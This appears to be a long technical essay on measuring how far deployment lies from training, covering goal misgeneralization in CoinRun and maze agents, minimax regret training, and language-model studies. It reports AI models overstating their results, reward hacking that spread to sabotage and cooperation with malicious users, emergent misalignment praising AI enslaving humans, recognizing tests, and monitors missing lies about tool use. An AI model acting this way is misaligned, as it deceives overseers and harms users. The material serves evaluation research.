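The monitor caught 70.0% of jailbreaks with both detectors, up from 46.3% with the classifier alone, but for insecure computer code the figure rose only from 0% to 0.6%. Perplexity helped most when much of a response was unusual, as in extreme flattery. When an assistant lied about one failed tool, only a few words were surprising, and averaging over the whole conversation diluted them. Any score averaged over a screen would dilute the moved coin in the same way.

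The detectors also flagged conversations that were unfamiliar but harmless. With the Mahalanobis distance included, the monitor flagged 98.4% of safe conversations that the researchers had translated into Swahili. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the detector's reference set cut this to 7.6% without reducing the average share of misconduct caught. This fix needs little data, but someone must first confirm that the unfamiliar material is harmless.

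Feng and colleagues also examined whether more varied training would make detectors unnecessary. For each kind of failure, they trained one classifier on the other six kinds and compared it with the combined alarms of six classifiers, each trained on one of those kinds. If variety itself improved generalization, the single classifier should have caught more failures. It clearly did for hidden tool use and scheming, but for most kinds the two results were similar. Some of the apparent generalization came from overlap between the test sets, since training on one kind of lie about tools improved detection of the other. An evaluator who holds out one kind of shift should therefore also hold out closely related kinds.

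## Measure how often the intended goal and a proxy disagree

General measures of distance mostly fail to single out the moved coin because they don't account for what the agent is supposed to do. An evaluator who suspects a particular proxy goal can instead count the situations in which the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour. For the CoinRun agent, these are the levels where running right misses the coin. Moving the coin raises the share of such levels from zero to nearly all, while changing the background leaves it at zero regardless of how many pixels differ.

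### Levels that separate two goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, gives exact definitions for this count. Let the reward functions $R$ and $\tilde R$ represent the intended goal and the proxy, respectively. $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the average return that a policy $\pi$ earns in level $\theta$ under $R$. The return is the total reward, with later rewards counting slightly less, so faster routes score higher.

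A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

Training on such a level can't discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy well, because doing so costs it nothing.

A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return for the intended goal:

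$$V^{R}(\pi;\theta)\;<\;\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-C\quad\text{for some }\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}V^{\tilde R}(\pi';\theta).$$

Moving the coin in a CoinRun level doesn't always separate the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the wall. A level with the coin on a high ledge is distinguishing, because the fastest run to the wall misses the coin. If the coin lies across the only route to the wall, the level is non-distinguishing, because the agent must touch the coin to get there.

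Because of the words "at least one", the count includes levels where a policy that pursues the proxy might still achieve the intended goal. In one of the researchers' mazes, the intended goal is for a mouse to find cheese, and the proxy is for it to reach the top-left corner. If walls cut off the corner, every policy does equally badly on the proxy, so every policy is optimal for it, including one that avoids the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, although a mouse trying to reach the corner might still find the cheese by chance.

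Three numbers then describe a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*:

- $\alpha$ is the share of training levels that are C-distinguishing.
- $\beta$ is the share of deployment levels that are C-distinguishing, and it must be larger than $\alpha$.
- $C$ is the loss that a level must allow before it counts.

All remaining levels must be non-distinguishing. This condition is strict because in many real tasks, pursuing the proxy will sometimes cause a loss slightly below $C$, and those situations fit neither definition.

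For the coin change, $\alpha$ is 0 and $\beta$ is close to 1. For the background change, both shares are 0, so it isn't a proxy-distinguishing shift. An evaluator who can't read the level generator's code can estimate $\alpha$ by sampling training levels. If none of 3,000 random levels is distinguishing, $\alpha$ is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

### A policy that training would accept

Friedl and colleagues' lemma concerned goals that are indistinguishable in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a similar result for training that includes a few levels that distinguish the goals. Real training rarely finds the best policy, so they assume that it may produce any policy whose average return is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\Lambda_{\rm train}$ and $\Lambda_{\rm deploy}$ are the distributions of levels in training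 and deployment.

Their first theorem is that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy in deployment and satisfies both

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\rm train})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\rm train})-\varepsilon$$

and

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\rm deploy})<\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\rm deploy})-\beta C.$$

In words, if distinguishing levels are rare enough in training, some policy scores well enough there to be accepted and then competently pursues the wrong goal in deployment. The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere and, in doing so, loses more than $C$ on each distinguishing level. In training, it loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels.

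Suppose 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing, the tolerance is 0.02, and $C$ is 0.5. The policy's average loss in training is at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, its average loss is more than $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. A developer who looked only at the training score would see an agent earning at least 99% of the best possible return.

The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, not that training will produce it. Among the acceptable policies, the one that training finds depends on its inductive biases, which the researchers deliberately leave out. In their experiments with ordinary training, all the runs of one maze game involved the same kinds of conflict between goals, but small changes to how the agent perceived the maze affected how often it went wrong.

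An agent may still follow the proxy when $\alpha$ exceeds $\varepsilon$. The proof allows for the worst case, in which following the proxy loses the full return on every distinguishing level. If it loses only slightly more than 0.5 on each, a policy that follows the proxy stays within the tolerance even when 3% of training levels are distinguishing, because its average loss is slightly more than 0.015. The tolerance is also hard to know in practice, because a developer usually can't calculate the best possible return and so can't tell how far below it training stopped.

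### How many such levels training needs

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents that differed in how often the coin appeared in a random place, from 0 to 20% of training levels. They then tested every agent on levels where the coin's position was always random. Agents trained with random coins in 2% of levels ran past the coin much less often than agents trained with none, and larger shares reduced the failure further. If the researchers used their usual 100,000 training levels, 2% is about 2,000 levels.

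*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) gives an earlier account of the experiment. In a comment, adamShimi noted that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels made the failure a third as frequent, but that agents died or got stuck more often as random coins became more common. He suggested that a few random coins might teach an agent that running right isn't enough before it becomes competent at anything more complicated. Adding levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy may therefore replace some goal failures with capability failures, which is another reason to count the two separately.

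Some of the randomly placed coins must have lain on the agent's normal route, so $\alpha$ was probably a little below 2%. By the first theorem, an agent that always ran right would have lost at most about 2% of its training reward. That loss was enough to change how agents from most training runs behaved on most levels, but in other games the loss must be far larger to have this effect.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze games on a 13 × 13 grid and varied $\alpha$ from one level in 100,000 to one in ten, with 0% and 100% for comparison:

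- In "Cheese in the Corner", the mouse should reach the cheese, and the proxy is the top-left corner.
- In "Cheese on a Dish", the mouse should reach the cheese, and the proxy is a dish that the cheese usually lies on.
- In "Keys and Chests", the mouse earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The proxy also values collecting keys. Ordinary training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, and distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

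With ordinary training on randomly generated levels, the agents pursued the proxy in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests unless at least about 10% of training levels were distinguishing, meaning levels where the proxy and the intended goal disagree. In Cheese on a Dish, about 1% was enough for the agents to pursue the intended goal. The agents that failed still did well on ordinary levels and reliably reached the corner or the dish on distinguishing ones, so they were competent but pursued the wrong goal.

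The lower threshold for the dish depended on how the researchers encoded the maze. The agent receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of thing. The researchers had marked the dish on six identical grids and the cheese on one, which made the dish easier to learn about. When they marked each on a single grid, even ordinary training worked fairly well with very small shares of distinguishing levels. The share $\alpha$ was the same in both versions, so a count of conflicts can't by itself predict what an agent will learn.

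Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with $\alpha$ at 0.1%, as ordinary training continued past 200 million steps, it gradually stopped producing agents that went for the dish. This fits the theorem, because longer training should bring the agent closer to the best return and so lower $\varepsilon$. When conflicts were rarer, longer training stopped helping, and even after 1.5 billion steps the agents were less reliable than most of those trained for 200 million steps with a method that searches for high-regret levels.

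### The connection to divergence

This count also explains what Ben-David and colleagues' bound on test error measures for a pair of goals. Suppose that an agent makes a single choice in each situation, such as whether to run on or jump to a ledge, and that each goal has exactly one best choice. Let $g$ be the policy that always makes the best choice for the intended goal and $p$ the one that always makes the best choice for the proxy. Suppose also that every wrong choice costs more than $C$. The two policies then disagree in exactly the distinguishing situations:

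$$\Pr_{\rm train}[g\ne p]=\alpha,\qquad \Pr_{\rm deploy}[g\ne p]=\beta.$$

The divergence in the bound is twice the largest change, over all pairs of policies in a class $H$, in how often the two policies disagree. If $g$ and $p$ are both in $H$, the largest change is at least as large as the change for this pair, so

$$d_{H\Delta H}\;\ge\;2\,\bigl|\Pr_{\rm deploy}[g\ne p]-\Pr_{\rm train}[g\ne p]\bigr|\;=\;2(\beta-\alpha).$$

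If the coin change has $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.9$, the divergence is at least 1.78 out of a possible 2, which is a very large shift by this measure. The background change contributes 0 for this pair, because $g$ and $p$ agree in every desert, as they did in every forest.

The full divergence may still be large for the background change. If $H$ also includes a policy that runs right in forests and stops in deserts, this policy never disagrees with $p$ in training and always does in deployment, so the divergence reaches its maximum of 2. Taking the largest change over all pairs therefore loses the ranking that a claim about goals requires, so the evaluator has to report $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a fixed pair. These shares are also easier to interpret than the divergence. If $g$ is always right, an agent that follows $p$ is wrong in 1% of training situations and 90% of deployment situations.

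The inequality also requires both policies to belong to $H$. It doesn't apply if the agent's representation leaves out the coin, because $g$ is then not in $H$.

The calculation also depends on treating a level as one choice. Suppose an evaluator instead compares single frames, and the two policies disagree in one frame out of a hundred in a distinguishing level. The same pair then contributes only $2\times0.89/100$, or about 0.018, although the agent still fails to get the coin if it misses that one jump. For longer tasks, an evaluator should count whole levels, or at least weight each decision by the loss a wrong choice would cause.

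### The proxy has to come first

The main objection to this approach is that someone has to think of a proxy before they can count how often it disagrees with the intended goal. A developer who never suspected that the agent might simply run to the right would have had no reason to calculate $\alpha$ for that proxy. A score of zero for one proxy also wouldn't rule out another, and the CoinRun agent seems to have learned two.

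Even a proxy that looks obvious can differ slightly from the one the model learned. In a maze game much like Cheese in the Corner, Langosco and colleagues placed the goal randomly within a region at the upper right corner and enlarged the region from one training run to the next. Once the region covers several squares, most training levels have the goal somewhere other than the corner, so $\alpha$ is already large for the proxy "go to the corner and stay there". Yet the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. They had probably learned something looser, such as "head for the upper right and then look around", which works in all of those training levels. An evaluator who counted conflicts with the stricter proxy would have been falsely reassured.

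An evaluator can reduce this risk by listing many proxies and reporting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each, but the list will be incomplete for any complex task. Two lines of research try to avoid needing a list, one by searching for situations where an agent does badly and the other by predicting the agent's goals based on how its developers trained it.

### Searching for high-regret levels

Regret, the loss compared with the best available choice, can also be calculated for a whole level:

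$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

An agent that runs past a coin it could have reached has high regret, whatever proxy it is pursuing. A program that searches for high-regret levels can therefore find distinguishing levels even if nobody has identified the proxy. In *minimax regret* training, such a program, called an adversary, searches for the distribution of levels where the current agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those levels to reduce its regret.

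The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues covers every policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable:

$$\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\le\min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon\;\;\Longrightarrow\;\;V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\rm deploy})\ge\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\rm deploy})-\varepsilon.$$

If an agent comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best against the hardest levels an adversary can choose, it is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best in deployment. This holds because an agent that can observe the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0. Any policy that the theorem covers therefore has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution of levels, including the one in deployment. In the earlier example, the loss in deployment falls from a possible 0.45 or more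 to at most 0.02.

This guarantee is much stronger than the first theorem might suggest is possible, but it is harder to achieve. An average tolerance of 0.02 lets an agent fail completely on 2% of levels, while a worst-case tolerance of 0.02 rules out complete failure on any level. The theorem also assumes that the adversary can build every kind of level that occurs in deployment, and that the reward is correct in all of them. If the agent can observe only part of a level, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee weakens.

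The adversary has to be rewarded for the agent's regret, not just for its low scores. When the researchers rewarded it for minimizing the agent's return, it filled its collection with unsolvable mazes, which have no regret because no agent could do better. In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the levels the adversary chose, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents had little to learn from such mazes and became bad even at ordinary ones.

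### Where the search succeeded and failed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two adversaries, each of which stores 4,096 high-regret levels for the agent to practise on. One, a version of prioritized level replay (PLR), can only replay levels that the ordinary generator has produced. The other, ACCEL, can also edit stored levels to make similar ones. In the main experiments, its edits could move walls or the mouse but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

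In Cheese in the Corner, both adversaries produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of the generator's levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training failed at that share. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact regret, which they calculated by solving each maze with a separate algorithm. It then prevented most of the misgeneralization in all three games at every share they tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000. The training took about twice as long as ordinary training because the agent had to play extra levels to measure its regret.

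Nobody can calculate the exact regret outside simple games, so a practical adversary estimates it by subtracting the agent's recent average return in a level from the highest return it has ever had there. This can fail badly if the agent has never done well. If a CoinRun agent has always run past the coin in a level, its best return and recent average are both 0, so the estimate is 0 and the adversary drops the level. The estimate becomes useful only after the agent has reached the coin by chance.

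Keys and Chests has this problem, because the levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy have few chests, and an agent rarely opens them quickly by chance. When ACCEL used estimated regret, it did worse there than ordinary training. The greater freedom to edit levels seems to have hurt performance by letting the adversary follow its mistaken estimates further.

The search also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the adversary to find, and neither adversary could help when there were none. When the researchers let ACCEL's edits move the cheese freely, it filled its store with distinguishing levels and prevented the failure even with $\alpha=0$. In CoinRun, an adversary able to move the coin could therefore find the problem unaided, but one that could only repaint the scenery never would. Someone still has to decide what the adversary may change, which is easier than naming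 the proxy but requires some of the same foresight.

The researchers placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze and found that even some agents that did well on average ignored it in particular positions. An evaluator who reports a low average regret should therefore also report the positions where regret was highest.

### Predicting preferences from training history

A developer could avoid some of this searching if they knew in advance which proxies a given training process tends to produce. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour in ten training runs from different random starts, which suggests that which proxy a model learns is at least partly predictable.

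Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict how an agent's goal generalises. They trained 298 agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had a second stage of training with a different target, and some runs included a distractor object that earned no reward. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. They tested every pair of 24 objects, which gave 276 test environments. These objects included a colour and two shapes that had never been targets.

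Many of these tests put an agent in a situation where goals that training did not distinguish lead to different behavior. For example, an agent trained only to reach red crosses might have learned to seek red things or to seek crosses, and placing it in a maze with a red ring and a black cross tests which it pursues.

The researchers first checked whether the agents had consistent preferences at all. They gave each object a score for each agent, using three quarters of that agent's choices, and predicted the remaining quarter from the difference between the scores:

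$$\Pr(A\text{ before }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The agents therefore behaved as if they ranked the objects, although nothing in training had required a consistent ranking. But this prediction requires data on an agent's other choices in new situations, so it can't be made before someone has tested the agent.

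Their second model uses only the training history. It describes an object by a list $\phi$ that marks its colour and shape, and calculates the value that the agent places on the object from ten adjustable numbers. For each stage of training, the model adjusts these numbers step by step in whatever direction would earn more reward. A table $M$ of similarities between features determines how far training on one feature raises or lowers the value of another. If all values start at zero and an agent trains fully on one target $\phi_g$ with no distractor, the value of another object $\phi'$ is

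$$v(\phi')=\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{\phi'^{\top}M\,\phi_g}{\phi_g^{\top}M\,\phi_g},$$

where $\tau$ reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their targets. Brown and Young fitted $M$ and $\tau$ to the behaviour of many agents, and anyone can use their published values to work out an example. For a target that is a red cross, the denominator is 12.57. The numerator is 8.65 for a black cross and 3.10 for a red ring. The black cross therefore gets 69% of the original target's value and the red ring 25%, so the model predicts that the agent will usually choose the cross. The agent that they trained on red crosses did strongly prefer crosses to red objects.

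They scored predictions by how far the predicted probabilities of the three outcomes lay from the observed ones, using a measure called KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. They compared the full model with a version that ignores the order of the stages, a version that considers only the last stage, and a guess that gives all three outcomes equal probability:

| Test | Full model | Order ignored | Last stage only | Equal guess |
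|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents left out of the fitting | 0.153 | 0.155 | 0.207 | 0.368 |
| Fitted on one-stage training, tested on two-stage | 0.185 | 0.202 | 0.264 | 0.378 |
| Fitted without distractors, tested with them | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.190 | 0.366 |

The model's error was less than half that of guessing, even when it was fitted only to agents trained in one stage and then tested on agents trained in two. On the agents used to fit it, the model identified the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases when scored on all three outcomes, and in 79.03% when scored on the two objects alone. Its error was still higher than the 0.092 reached by scores fitted directly to each agent's own choices.

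Agents still valued features of their first target after a second training stage that didn't involve those features. When the two targets shared a feature, agents valued that feature more, and the second target's new feature less, than they otherwise would have. The order of the stages could noticeably change an agent's preferences in particular cases, but the table shows that accounting for it made predictions only slightly more accurate overall.

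With such a model, an evaluator could weight each proxy by how likely it is. If training history gave a 30% chance that an agent had learned to run right, and an agent following that proxy would lose 0.5 in 90% of deployment levels, the expected loss from it would be $0.3\times0.9\times0.5=0.135$. The result depends on the accuracy of the 30% estimate, and the table of similarities behind that estimate may not carry over to other agents. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas the agent that Langosco and colleagues trained on yellow lines followed colour. Both teams used image-processing networks trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

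Brown and Young acknowledge that they tested one network design, one algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single random start for each agent. Their model also needs a list of features from which goals might be built. The list they used contains only colours and shapes, and the objects appeared in random places, so the model cannot represent a preference for a location. Without a feature for position, it could not have predicted that the agent in CoinRun would run to the right.

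## Apply the measures to large language models

The training distribution of a large language model is itself hard to establish. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, a small model by current standards, was trained on about four trillion tokens of text. Its developer, the research institute AI2, publishes its training data, but most companies don't. Pretraining on such text is also only the first of several training stages.

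These later stages can change how well a model handles unfamiliar material. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) follows several open models through these stages. Fine-tuning on example answers, or on people's preferences between answers, improved performance on data similar to the fine-tuning data but made the models less robust on other data. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check increased reward but made the models' answers less varied. An evaluator who compared a new situation only with the pretraining text would miss both effects.

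### Is the model's own surprise a circular measure?

Nobody has a good account of what lies inside a language model's training distribution. If a network learns a function of one number, an analyst can mark the training inputs on a line and check whether a new input falls among them. Sequences of tokens have no natural order. The numbers in a representation do, but no single number has a fixed meaning that would make it a useful scale. People can easily name some texts that are familiar to a model and some that are strange, but this doesn't tell them how to place the texts in between.

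Log-loss can serve as a measure of distance, since it is higher for texts to which the model assigns lower probability. Critics object that this is circular. If "out-of-distribution" just means that the model assigns a text low probability, then calling a situation out-of-distribution does little to explain why the model failed.

The objection is right about explanation but goes too far if it rules out prediction. An evaluator can calculate a prompt's log-loss before the model answers, then check whether prompts with higher log-loss get worse answers. A circular measure could not fail such a check, but measures of surprise sometimes do. In Mondorf and colleagues' word problems, the perplexity of an answer identified errors slightly less well than guessing. However, log-loss can't show what the training data covered, because a model that has learned general patterns also has low log-loss on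 much text that it wasn't trained on.

Another reply is that the relevant dimensions are abstract, such as honesty or following instructions. Language models do represent such features, so an evaluator could in principle measure how far a situation lies from training along each of them. But a model can also learn narrower features, such as honesty when somebody can check the answer. If somebody could check every answer that was rewarded in training, the reward may have strengthened the narrower feature. The general and narrower features resemble the two goals in CoinRun, and any list of dimensions drawn up in advance may omit the one that training affected.

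Intuitions about distance also become unreliable in spaces this large. In a representation of about 8,000 numbers, two random directions are usually within about one degree of perpendicular, so a short step in a random direction rarely leads back toward the training data. Covering more of the space also takes many more examples. Doubling the range of 20 independent features multiplies the volume by $2^{20}$, or about a million, so the same number of examples would be about a million times sparser.

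Evaluators therefore use substitutes that measure something narrower. They can search an open corpus for matching text, train a small model on data with known gaps, alter a familiar task, or write a task that is too new or too secret to have been in the training data.

### Searching an open corpus for the longest match

If the training text is public, a program can search it. At each position in a new text, the program finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs somewhere in the corpus. An *∞-gram* model then predicts the next token from whatever followed that run in the corpus. Suppose the longest matching run is "capital of Burkina Faso is", which occurs 40 times, and "Ouagadougou" comes next in 36 of them. The ∞-gram model gives "Ouagadougou" a probability of 0.9. (These counts are invented.)

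Li, Agrawal and colleagues did this for TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions. The longest match was four tokens in 46.61% of cases and three or fewer in another 25.41%. Only 1.34% of matches were longer than eight tokens. By this measure, nearly every question is new, even if it asks about a fact the corpus states many times in other words. A long match is good evidence that a model has trained on a passage, but the model may have trained on the same information even when the match is short.

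They also measured how closely a language model's predictions follow the corpus. They calculated the rank correlation between the probabilities that the ∞-gram model and the language model gave to the target answers, throughout the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open models. For models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters, the correlation peaked partway through and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA improved mainly after that peak. Short matching sequences thus predicted the models' performance less well as the models learned to use longer contexts.

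The method has the same weakness with goals as compression. Suppose a language model plays CoinRun from written descriptions of the levels. Moving the coin breaks the match with the training data at one phrase, "beside the wall", while changing the background to a desert breaks it wherever the text mentions scenery. The method therefore also measures the background change as larger than the coin's move.

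For a closed model, an open corpus is only a substitute for the actual training data. If a long passage also appears in public web text, the model probably trained on it. But the open corpus can't be used to check the company's own fine-tuning data, which is where the model would have picked up a goal it learned late in training.

### Training on data with known gaps

Researchers who write the training data themselves know exactly what is missing from it. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) built 50-token sequences by inserting facts into templates. A fact is a pair of tokens that belong together, like a country and its capital. A template sets where the two tokens go and surrounds them with random filler, in which each token depends on the one before. With 100 facts and 10 templates, 1,000 combinations are possible.

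The researchers varied how many templates each fact appeared in during training. This left out 900 combinations of fact and template when each fact appeared in only one template, and 100 when each appeared in nine. They trained small four-layer transformers on the remaining combinations, then gave each model the first half of a sequence and checked whether it completed the sequence with the right fact, in the right place, surrounded by the right kind of filler.

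Every model eventually got perfect scores on combinations from training, however few templates each fact had appeared in. Results on missing combinations depended on the number of templates per fact and on how the templates differed. If the templates put facts in different places, models trained on each fact in only one or two templates learned where to put it much more slowly, or never learned. If the filler followed different rules in different templates, long training with little variety worsened the models' predictions of it. For some kinds of template, further training never made up for very low variety. More varied training was slower at first but gave better results in the end.

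Every missing combination joins a familiar fact to a familiar template, so a taxonomy would classify them all alike. But whether a model could handle one depended on how varied the rest of its training was. A fact that has appeared in only one template is much like a coin that has always been beside the wall, because the model has had no evidence that the fact can occur without that template or the coin without the wall.

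Behnia and colleagues also showed that the models had enough capacity to avoid these failures, since parameters that solve every combination exist at any level of variety. When they copied the layers that convert between tokens and numbers from a model with varied training, the remaining layers could learn a general solution from the same narrow data. Two models can therefore be equally far from a test by any comparison of data, yet one can pass and the other fail because training led them to different solutions.

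These models are tiny, and their "facts" are arbitrary pairs of symbols. The experiment describes a gap exactly, but it doesn't show the size of the gaps in a commercial model's training.

### Altering a familiar task

Evaluators who can't inspect the training data can change a task that the model probably trained on. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned school mathematics questions into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. The models they tested did worse when only the numbers changed, and much worse when the researchers added a sentence that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one question, somebody picks kiwis over three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Such additions lowered accuracy by up to 65% across the models tested.

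These models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of what current ones can do. The design is still useful because the evaluator controls the size and type of the change. Adding a distracting sentence can leave the correct calculation unchanged, so the shortest program that solves the original question needs only to ignore the extra words to solve the new one.

However, accuracy may drop either because the model memorized the original question or because the altered question is harder. If people who have never seen either version also do worse on the altered one, at least part of the drop comes from difficulty.

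In Mondorf and colleagues' word problems, edit distance predicted errors reasonably well within one template. But it would be a poor measure of a change in what a user wants, because opposite requests, such as "Delete the old backups" and "Don't delete the old backups", can differ by one word.

### Tasks that are new or secret

A model can't have trained on a task written after its *training cut-off*, the date after which no new material entered its training data. Keeping an older task secret offers similar protection. A task's date and secrecy are easier to establish than the contents of a training corpus, but neither guarantees that the task is unlike earlier ones. A mathematics question written last week may need the same steps as one from a 1990s textbook.

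ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the organizers keep some of the games private. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives a score of 79% on the standard set-up for Claude Fable 5.2.

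The rise shows that models got much better at games of this kind. It is less informative about how they handle situations nobody foresaw, because by November the developers had known the format for eight months. A private game can be new to a model whose developers already know the general style. In Chollet's terms, keeping the games private protects a test of system-centric generalization better than a test of developer-aware generalization.

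Astra's two scores also show that performance depends on more than novelty. Its training was the same in both runs, but changing the set-up changed its score by almost 30 percentage points. An evaluator who plots scores against distance from training therefore has to keep the set-up fixed.

The date mattered even more in a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. Two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the human method. Given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but still didn't fully solve the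 task.

This tested whether the older models could invent a method, but for the newer ones it was at least partly a test of carrying out a known method, even though the instructions and scoring were the same. The newer models' better results may come from greater ability, from knowing the method, or from both, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Anyone who claims a task is novel based on its date therefore has to name the model too, because the claim won't hold for later models trained on the answer.

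### Narrow training that changes remote behaviour

Behaviour and values raise a further difficulty, because feedback from the world corrects factual mistakes more readily than bad aims. If a model has learned a wrong rule about logarithms, its code will fail or its bridge design won't add up, and it can look for the error. A model that has learned to flatter people as well as help them gets no such signal, and if it reflects on its tendencies, it judges them by the values it already has. The same distance from training may therefore weaken a claim about a model's values more than a claim about its competence.

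Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of conduct spreading unexpectedly far. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, paired with answers that contained security flaws the assistant didn't mention. They then asked the model about other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including some that praised AI enslaving humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers.

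A question about ruling the world is far from a request for code by almost any measure of text similarity. An evaluator who expected the effect of fine-tuning to fade with distance would have looked for bad conduct in other programming tasks and predicted none in answers to that question.

A control experiment makes the problem for text-based measures clearer. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. The assistant's side of the two training sets was the same, so a compressor would place the sets close together, but they had very different effects on the model's conduct. The difference seems to have come from what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions.

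Similarity of format did have some influence. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to continue lists of numbers with numbers that have sinister associations. These models gave misaligned answers only when the format of a question closely resembled that of the training examples. So the effect can spread to very different subjects but disappear when the format changes slightly, and a single measure of distance would not show this difference.

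Later work found that ordinary safety training can create such a boundary. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real programming tasks. It learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. After the researchers trained it to behave well in ordinary chat conversations, it did well on tests that resembled chats but continued to misbehave as an agent. Conclusions drawn from the chat tests would therefore have been wrong about its use as an agent, which mattered more.

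The closest thing to an advance prediction comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), in which Chen, Arditi and colleagues measured movement in one chosen direction instead of overall distance. To find the direction for a trait such as sycophancy, they had a model answer questions once under instructions to show the trait and once under instructions to avoid it, then subtracted the average representations. Call the result $v$, scaled to length 1. For each training prompt $x_i$, they compared the answer in the training data, $y_i$, with the answer $y_i'$ that the model would have given anyway:

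$$\Delta P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,y_i')\bigr)\cdot v.$$

Here $h$ is the representation of an answer and $n$ is the number of training examples. If $\Delta P$ is large, the training data push the model toward the trait. Calculating $\Delta P$ requires no fine-tuning, and models fine-tuned on data with higher values tended to show more of the trait. The correlation between the trait and how far fine-tuning actually moved the model in the trait's direction was between 0.76 and 0.97.

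This result is much better than any obtained with a general distance, but the evaluator has to name the trait first, just as someone who counts conflicts between goals has to name the proxy. The formula also predicts how strongly a trait will appear, but not in which situations. None of these experiments measured each test question's distance from the fine-tuning data to check whether misconduct declined as that distance grew.

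Experiments from 2026 suggest why distance between topics may be the wrong thing to measure. Barzdukas and colleagues rewarded their model on questions with one label, which strengthened a character that also determined its answers under the other label. If fine-tuning selects among characters learned in pretraining, it should change the model's behavior wherever the selected character would act differently, even on distant topics. The broad benefits that Jagadeesh and colleagues found may have spread in a similar way.

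### A model that can tell a test from real use

Tests are meant to support claims about deployment, so deployment's distance from the tests matters as much as its distance from training. Language models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. A model that does this is classifying situations as tests or deployment, so its success rate gives a lower limit on how far apart the two are. The classifier test on representations relies on the same reasoning.

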